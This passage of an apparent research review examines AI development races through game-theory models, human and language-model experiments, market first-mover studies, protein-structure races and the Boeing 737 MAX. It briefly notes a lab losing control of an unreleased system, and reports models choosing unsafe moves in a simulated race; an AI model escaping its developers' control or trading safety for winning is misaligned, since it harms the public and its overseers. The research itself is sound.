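A level of deployment that is too low for the firms may be right for everyone else, because the firms count only the damage they have to pay for. In this example, if consumers gain as much from a safe technology as its maker earns, the public is better off with both firms waiting once the total damage from an unsafe technology exceeds about 1,100. More generally, Choi and colleagues show that when the possible damage is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither firm deploys early.

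Competition distorts decisions most when the risk is moderate. In the cases that Choi and colleagues work through, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises. At still higher risk, neither would deploy early even if they decided together.

Both failures depend on the assumption that firms can withdraw a dangerous product and carry on. A launch is much less useful as an experiment if a bad result ends everything.

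### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

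A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A lead increases profit only while it lasts, because the race has no endpoint and no single prize.

An invented example shows how the incentives work. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 30% a year, while a rival at full speed lowers it by 20%. Two racing firms therefore each grow by 10% a year. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed, so two firms that keep level with it grow by 5%. Let the risk of disaster be the same at any distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three regions:

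| Risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms can end up doing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between 5% and 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

The lower boundary is 5%, the extra growth that two firms get by racing together (10% minus 5%). If the risk is smaller than that, racing is worthwhile even after allowing for disaster, and either firm can secure the benefit by racing alone. The upper boundary is 15%, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing (half of 30%). If the risk is higher than that, a firm would rather spend some time at the safe level, even against a rival that never slows.

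Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a risk of 10% a year and future profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing together is worth ten times a firm's current annual profit and racing only 6.7 times, so both firms prefer pacing. But if each is convinced that the other will always race, neither gains by slowing down alone.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 6%. Patience also favours pacing when the risk grows with distance, since the worst danger comes late in a race. But when the risk rises steadily with distance, racing can remain a stable outcome even if safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development.

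Fiercer competition for customers can make pacing easier, because two racing firms would mostly take profits from each other and so would give up little by slowing down together. If a racing rival lowered a firm's profit by 25% a year instead of 20%, the lower boundary would drop from 5% to 2.5%.

A firm that is ahead can slow down because the danger depends only on the most capable model in the world. While the leader holds at the safety threshold, its rival can catch up at full speed without adding any risk. Once they are level, both follow the threshold, and the leader has lost its advantage but protected its profits.

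Letting a follower catch up pays off for the leader only if the follower stops racing once it draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that lets a determined racer catch up ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The same slowdown pays off against a rival that is willing to stop racing. Such a rival holds back because it knows that if it pushed on, the leader would race right behind it, leaving both in danger and neither with much of a lead.

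The pause also has to come early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, a leader prefers to keep racing, because pausing would leave it exposed to the danger for a long time while its lead shrank. Closer to the threshold, it may race a little further before pausing.

These conditions favour cooperation. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, and safety research advances without using their resources, whereas labs in Gan's model had to spend compute on it. A real lab has to guess how far its models are from safe, and two labs that guess differently may each believe that the other is racing.

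### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also work out how much secrecy is possible before pacing breaks down. They add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. Suppose the lag is a year. In the example above, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed doubles its rate of progress, so by the time its rival finds out, the firm is ahead by half a year of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it will never close the gap, because both firms will be going at full speed.

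How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on how much they fear a race. If the risk above the threshold is 10% a year, pacing works with any lag up to almost six years. If the risk is 6%, just above the lower boundary, the limit is about one year. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long, so firms in a rapidly changing industry would need to see each other's progress within months or even weeks.

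Outside the middle region, the lag doesn't affect whether firms can pace. Below 5%, they won't pace even if they can see everything, and above 15%, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

A lab could make restraint easier for everyone by letting outsiders report on its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company, which would shorten the lag without requiring the lab to release anything.

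The model probably understates the problem of secrecy because it assumes that a hidden AI system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A real lab can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so its lead would grow while it remained secret. The lab could also lose control of the system, or have it stolen, before anyone outside knew that it existed.

### When a shared disaster stops being a reason to wait

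Fear of disaster restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because slowing down reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a situation in which this fear doesn't restrain them. Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence. The system is more likely to be safe the more time is spent on safety research, and an unsafe system ruins both players, whoever deployed it.

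Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each player 200. The player that deploys first takes the whole prize. Judged on its own, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 62.5, because 80% of 62.5 is 50, which equals the deployment cost of 10 plus the expected loss of 40 (20% of 200).

If a player believes its rival will deploy immediately whenever it waits, the shared loss of 40 cancels out, as it did for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' firms. The player will then deploy for any prize above 12.5, which is enough to cover the cost of 10. Between 12.5 and 62.5, a range the paper calls the "suicide region", the player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

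A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the loss from ruin were 400 instead of 200, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 112.5. The paper therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race merely by showing how bad a disaster could be. An accident might also convince the players that their systems are less likely to work, but the effect would be modest. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 40%, the lower limit would rise only to 25.

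Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an additional reason to hurry. A player that believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because going first appears to avoid an expected loss of 20. Two rivals can both reason this way, even though at least one of them must be wrong about being the more careful. The paper points to similar reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

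Sharing the prize would close the suicide region, but in the example the follower would have to receive about 44% of it. Liability that falls only on the player that deploys also helps, because that loss does not drop out of the comparison. An extra liability of 100 for an unsafe deployment would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 37.5. Fully aligning private decisions with the two players' joint interest would require a liability of 400, twice the cost of ruin to each. No company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, so the paper proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate.

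Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

In the model's harshest case, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. Two equally capable states will keep to a mutual pause if each thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. Between these two figures, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each needs to trust the other to pause. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both figures.

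In the RAND Corporation study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the first-mover advantage, though the countries may still choose to race.

In both the pessimistic and the hopeful model, the disaster can be enormous and the loser can be left with nothing. The models differ on whether holding back makes the system eventually deployed any safer. In the suicide region, a player that waits leaves the decision to a rival whose system is just as dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, the world is safe.

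Changing that assumption brings the second model's results close to the first's. Suppose that pausing cut the risk from 15% to 10% instead of to zero, while slowing development just as much. Two equal states would then keep to a mutual pause only if catastrophe were at least 6.0 times as bad as victory is good, up from 1.6. If pausing did not reduce the risk at all, they would not keep to the pause however bad the catastrophe.

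Both extremes are unrealistic. A state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still build superintelligence first, so "pausing" looks more like careful development than a moratorium, and care seems unlikely to remove the risk entirely. The pessimistic model assumes that a rival is ready to deploy as soon as a player hesitates. That may be true of two labs a week apart, but a lab with a large lead has time to make its system safer before anyone else can deploy.

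### When a lead gives a lab time

A lead is most useful to a lab that knows how long the lead is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far from ready can ignore the race for a while and deploy only when deployment is worthwhile on its own. With the numbers above, it would wait for a prize of 62.5 instead of 12.5. A lab that is a year ahead but fears it may be only a week ahead benefits much less from its lead.

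The lead also has to be large compared with what a rival can gain by cutting corners. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose the leader's advantage is a third larger than the boost a state gets from racing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses even though its rival races. Its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the risk of catastrophe is under 6%, compared with 15% if both race. All the remaining risk comes from the follower, which races because it would probably lose otherwise.

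Some followers have good reasons to wait. By Choi and colleagues' reasoning, a follower can learn from the leader's launch if the two companies' systems are likely to share the same flaws and the follower's own tests are unreliable. It will wait if it would lose few customers by launching second. A leader with such a rival can take longer over safety work without losing its place, though it will bear the risk of going first.

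Whether the leader slows down also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down because it expects its rival to draw level and then slow down as well. If it expects the rival to race past, slowing down could lose it the lead, so it may do better to race, particularly when safety research is far behind.

Labs are most likely to rush deployment when one of them is close to winning the race. If the first lab to reach some capability captures nearly all the rewards, a follower that sees the leader about to succeed has little to lose by deploying an unsafe system immediately. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race but trigger a rush to deploy at the end.

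Fudenberg and Koh favour more openness about internal models. Their argument has no such exception because the race they model has no end, so a firm that falls behind can catch up later and still earn a profit. Whether a lab should reveal how far ahead it is therefore depends on what its rivals would lose by coming second.

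## Experimental races with people and language models

In most of the models described so far, labs work out which option benefits them most and choose it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, or may copy their rivals. Researchers have tested this by putting people, and more recently language models, into simplified AI races and recording how often they skip safety precautions.

### The original race game

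The experiments use versions of a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers race to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. In each round, a developer makes either a safe move, which costs something, or an unsafe move, which is free and faster. Every round brings in a little income, and faster developers get more of it. The first to finish wins a large prize, which developers share if they tie. A developer that plays unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and this is more likely the more often it has played unsafe.

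The simulated developers in this model play the game repeatedly and tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than calculating a best strategy. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

Whether safe or unsafe play spreads depends largely on how the prize, averaged over the length of the race, compares with the income from each round. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings in 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, and unsafe play takes over unless a setback is very likely. If it takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, and safe play can spread even at levels of risk where it would not in a short race. A large prize that is near therefore encourages carelessness, much as a large prize gap does in the earlier models.

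If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the race is short, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when the chance of a setback is below 33%. But unsafe play spreads as long as the chance is below 78%, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, the population drifts into unsafe play even though everyone would earn more if all played safe. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when a setback also hurt the other developers.

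This trap depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found much less unsafe play when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Giving every developer the same small number of rivals made almost no difference. The handful of frontier labs all compete with one another, so this effect probably protects them little.

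### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this game. They recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired each one with a stranger. They asked both players to act as companies racing for technological supremacy.

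In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between moves labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. After each round, both players could see what the other had done and how far ahead or behind they were. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged about nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

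Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

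For players who make the same move throughout, the average earnings are:

| Earnings in units | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, if both always play unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe player against a safe one | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe player against an unsafe one | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

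At the two higher risks, a pair does far better by playing safe, but each player has a strong incentive to cheat a little. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people in both groups played unsafe 56% of the time. Appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles that ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, didn't predict how people played.

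The first result is surprising because the difference in risk was large. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner who played unsafe 56% of the time would lose everything about half the time.

After these results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, which played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. The three groups also took part in different months and differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the risk.

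### Copying a rival and falling behind

The results supported neither hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, depending on the regression. At the upper figure, a player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either move would have about a 70% chance of playing unsafe. People who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

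Players tend to copy each other's safe moves as well as their unsafe ones. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the same two firms may end up racing or pacing depending on what each expects of the other. It also gives some support to the hope that a lab can encourage its rivals to be careful by being careful first.

The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. Four of the main regressions include the players' positions. In two, position is modeled as having the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, and that effect is not statistically significant. If anything, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more. In the other two, the effect can depend on both players' last moves. Being ahead was then associated with less unsafe play after both had played safe, but only one of the two results was significant at the 5% level.

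In that one regression, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. But for players whose own last move was unsafe, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. In the preregistered type of regression, neither position nor the rival's last move was significant at the 5% level, though both came close.

A real effect of falling behind could be hard to see in these data. Unsafe moves are faster, so people inclined to make them tend to get ahead, which makes leaders look reckless even if being in the lead makes people more careful.

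The rules also make unsafe play less risky for a player who is behind. Losers can't suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units a round from unsafe play and face risk only if they catch up. Some of what looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be a calculation about payoffs. Real laggards don't have this protection, because even a company in third place can release a dangerous model.

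Older economic experiments with tournaments suggest that people gamble more when they are losing. In these tournaments, the prize depends on how a person's score compares with others' scores. Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one turn left, and the leader takes a certain 20 points. Taking the same 20 guarantees defeat. A coin flip between 0 and 35 yields fewer points on average but gives the player an even chance of winning. In their review of these experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low and when more of the reward goes to the winner. But the results vary with the rules, gender and whether someone won or lost earlier contests.

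The finding about winner-take-all rewards is the closest thing to an experimental test of the prize gap. But tournament experiments rarely include the trade-off that matters for AI, in which a risky choice speeds up progress but makes a later failure more likely.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game: two small GPT models from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The Anh Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on this study. In each race, the same model controlled both companies. The researchers then compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

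Over those rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Over whole races, five of the models responded to risk in quite different ways:

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
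| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

All three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was cautious throughout. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on almost every move at the lowest maximum risk (10%) and almost never at the highest (90%). Each was the better choice for the pair, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at 10% and far less at 90%.

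People differed from one another much more than copies of a model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races by sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns, and nearly all of the Claude models' races fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average most closely but was also the most erratic of the models, with more than half of its races fitting none of the eleven patterns.

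A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

The instructions given to the models could outweigh all of these effects. In five of the seven models, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious. People's appetite for risk again barely predicted how they played. Results that depend so heavily on a sentence in the prompt are poor evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

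It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race after a move correctly only 22% of the time. The larger models may do much better.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small GPT models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are far above its 54% average in the two-company races, but those races came from a separate test, and adding companies also changed the income from each round and the length of the prompt. The study therefore can't show whether more competitors lead to less safety.

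Position had no consistent effect in these larger races either. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the executive as a keen risk-taker, it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This may be the same problem as in the human data, where playing unsafe moves players into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

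### Simulation games

Tabletop exercises give players far more freedom than a game with two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, players act as AI developers and governments such as those of the United States and China. They can consider alliances, politics and national security, which the two-button game leaves out.

Gruetzemacher, who led a study of the game, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025) that the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. Players sometimes still prioritized AI safety if they treated it as part of national security. His team also built an online version, but players tended to lose interest or start answering email, so he considers the in-person games more informative.

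If a change of US leadership can alter the race this much, pressure from rivals is only one influence on how much care players take. But the exercises can't separate these influences as an experiment can, because many things change at once from one game to the next, and players may act out what they already believe about AI races.

### How much carries over to labs

In the human experiment, the prize was worth £2 and the session took about 20 minutes. Higher stakes could make a lab's managers more careful than the volunteers or more afraid of losing, and the experiment can't show which.

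A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models of shared catastrophe a careless winner harms everyone. If the risk were shared, some people might hold back to avoid harming others, while some might decide that their own caution was pointless because a rival could ruin them anyway.

Players also saw every safe and unsafe move as soon as the round ended. Labs can see when a competitor releases a model, but they usually can't see how long the competitor spent testing it or how much compute went to safety research. A lab that responds to rivals as these volunteers did would have to guess how careful they had been, and it might mistake a fast release for a careless one.

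The experiment's largest gap on first-mover advantage is that every volunteer had a rival and every race had the same prize. Without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to having a rival. Unsafe moves also paid more in every round, so some people may have chosen them for the extra income rather than to win.

A direct test of whether the prize explains unsafe play would give some pairs a smaller prize gap, such as 55 units for the winner and 45 for the loser instead of 100 and nothing. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, playing unsafe once against an always-safe rival would earn an average of about 58.9 units, just below the 59 from playing safe throughout. If people still played unsafe more than half the time, the size of the prize would be a poor explanation for their behaviour.

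## What races in science and other industries show

The volunteers in the race experiment played for £2, whereas companies have raced for whole markets and scientists for their careers. Records of some of these races show who won and how good the work was. They can help answer whether going first benefits AI labs in the long run and whether racing makes their work worse.

### Do pioneers keep their markets?

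By the early 1990s most studies had found that the first companies to enter a market had an advantage over later entrants. Research based on two large business databases put the average pioneer's market share at about 30%. But *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) pointed out that both databases covered only companies that had survived and relied on someone at each company to report when it had entered the market. In one database, 52% of companies called themselves pioneers, sometimes several for the same product.

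Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written while each market was developing. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to video recorders. They could identify the pioneer, the first company to sell the product, in 36 categories. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling the product under its original brand name. They also tracked "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow.

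| | Pioneers in earlier studies | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Mostly not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Survivor bias explains about half of the difference between 30% and 10%. The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, but the failures had none, which brings the overall average down to 10%. The other half probably arose because successful later entrants were listed as pioneers. Xerox, for example, entered the copier market nine years after 3M.

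The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to heavy investment in building the market, which may be right. But a company counts as an early leader only if it is already successful, so the comparison can't show that a typical company would do better to wait.

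Market share is also a poor guide to profit. A pioneer that later disappears may have earned a good return while it had the market to itself. But a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen found that going first reduced profits in the long run, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

These results weaken the argument that an AI lab must launch first to keep its customers. They are less relevant to a race to automate research. Pioneers in the post-war markets typically led for five years, which would be an extremely long lead for a frontier lab. If automated research speeds up further AI progress, even a lead of a few months might matter.

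### When a lead lasts

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that whether a pioneer stays ahead depends partly on how fast the technology and the market change. Pioneers have the best chance when both change slowly. Slow market growth, for example, gives the pioneer time to win over new groups of customers as they appear.

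Golder and Tellis found that pioneers of durable goods, such as dishwashers and cameras, failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for goods such as soap and soft drinks. They attribute the difference to faster technical change in durable goods. Some European mobile phone companies similarly lost their advantage when third-generation networks arrived. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) uses their case to test the theory that technical change weakens first-mover advantage.

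A longer head start helps in slower markets. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and reports that pioneers gained a larger market-share advantage when the next company took longer to enter. Even so, second entrants had caught up after a little over two decades. The study included only surviving brands, so it probably overstates the pioneers' advantage.

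Companies cited as examples of first-mover advantage may not have been first. Zawya's *First mover truths* presents Sony's Walkman as a pioneering product whose basic design barely changed for a decade while its market grew enormously. Sony still led the market when Golder and Tellis collected their data, but by their definition it was a successful follower. They list Panasonic as the first company to sell a personal stereo, in 1970, nine years before the Walkman.

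In Suarez and Lanzolla's theory, pioneers do worst when the technology and the market are both changing fast, as they are in frontier AI. However, they treat the pace of change as part of a company's environment. A lab that uses its own models for research sets some of that pace itself, and fast progress might then help the leader pull away.

### Does racing make the work worse?

Tellis and Golder later extended their research to 66 markets. In an excerpt from their book, published by MarketingProfs, they warn that the urge to be first often leads companies to launch incomplete and flawed products. This is hard to test in most industries because nobody measures quality consistently, but structural biology is an exception.

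Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure for accuracy. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 of these structures, each the first released for its protein. They reasoned that an important protein attracts more teams, so each team is more likely to be beaten and has more reason to hurry. If so, the structures of the most important proteins should be the least accurate.

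Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential, meaning how important it looked in advance, by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They used only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rankings.

They measured speed as the time between collecting X-ray data from a protein crystal and depositing the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can take the longest, so they treat their results on speed with more caution. For quality, they combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data captured, how well the proposed shape fitted data the scientists set aside for checking, and how many parts of the protein's backbone were bent at implausible angles. The archive calculates or verifies the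 scores itself, which prevents scientists from inflating them.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about being beaten. If important proteins were harder in some way that size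 doesn't capture, these groups should have struggled with them too.

As a structure's potential rose, the quality of the structural-genomics groups' work fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the quality of other scientists' work fell much more. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. They estimate that competition made scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared somewhat about being first.

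The same groups also show that speed alone is a poor measure of care. They finished more than a year faster than other scientists on average, partly because they rarely wrote a paper about the structure, and their work was generally at least as good. Likewise, a lab that tests a model for two weeks may be more efficient than one that takes two months.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined having promising early results for a project. Those told a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. The difference may be small because scientists are reluctant to admit they would cut corners, or because they plan to save time mostly in other ways. Researchers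 in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would work faster with a rival.

This evidence that competition can make people less careful is stronger than the evidence from laboratory games, because the scientists' careers were at stake. They also often didn't know how far along their rivals were, much like AI labs whose rivals have unreleased models. But the archive's data measure accuracy, not safety. Most of the damage was also repairable. Later teams solved many of the same proteins again and closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI lab can similarly fix a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't undo a catastrophe.

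### What it costs to come second

The pressure to hurry should depend on how much worse it is to lose than to win. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this difference directly in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams had each deposited a structure of the same protein before a rival's result became public. They call the team whose structure came out second "scooped".

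Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, which left the losers with 44% of the combined total, so these races were far from winner-take-all. Being scooped also hurt careers. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

These teams had already finished when they lost, so the figures are for teams that came a very close second. Teams that were still working when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results, partly because they added new material to make up for losing. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival had published the same structure.

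Reputation also affected the prize gap. A well-known lab that beat a relatively unknown one received 65% of the two labs' citations, but when the unknown lab won, it received only 46%, less than the famous lab it had beaten. An AI company with a strong brand and many existing customers might lose little by launching second, though citations are at best a loose analogy for sales.

Scientists thought that losing was much worse than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about being scooped and compared their answers with the archive:

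| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project is published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein restricted the data to the cases most similar to the survey question.

An error of this size could greatly affect how much safety a leading lab chooses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would choose a safety level of 95% if enmity (the relative prize gap) were 0.21, but only 34% if it were 0.59. If labs overestimate the prize gap as badly as these scientists did, they may take risks that aren't worth taking even from their own point of view. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI companies.

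Belief in first-mover advantage may be difficult to correct. *Believing in First Mover Advantage* (2007) describes experiments in which presenting the opposite idea, that a company can win by responding rapidly, was not enough to overcome people's faith in moving first. People's own experience shaped their beliefs, including those of professionals with business experience.

Another approach is to make second place more valuable. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they still consider a scooped paper. In the simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding whoever publishes first led scientists to run smaller, less reliable studies, and better rewards for second place reduced the damage. The windfall clause described earlier relies on the same principle. But a journal gives up little by changing its rules, whereas a leading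 AI lab would have to give up money.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Errors in aircraft design are more likely to kill people than errors in protein structures. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated, and its majority staff published the final report in September 2020.

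Boeing was trying to catch up in this race. Airbus had launched the fuel-saving A320neo in December 2010, and in 2011 Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The committee found that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down new features such as MCAS.

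The inquiry therefore established that competitive pressure influenced decisions, but it could not establish that Boeing would have designed MCAS safely without Airbus close behind. The committee also blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information, and a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to the company. Commentators have often blamed Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, arguing that managers then began to put finance ahead of engineering. If they are right, a less competitive market might not have prevented the crashes.

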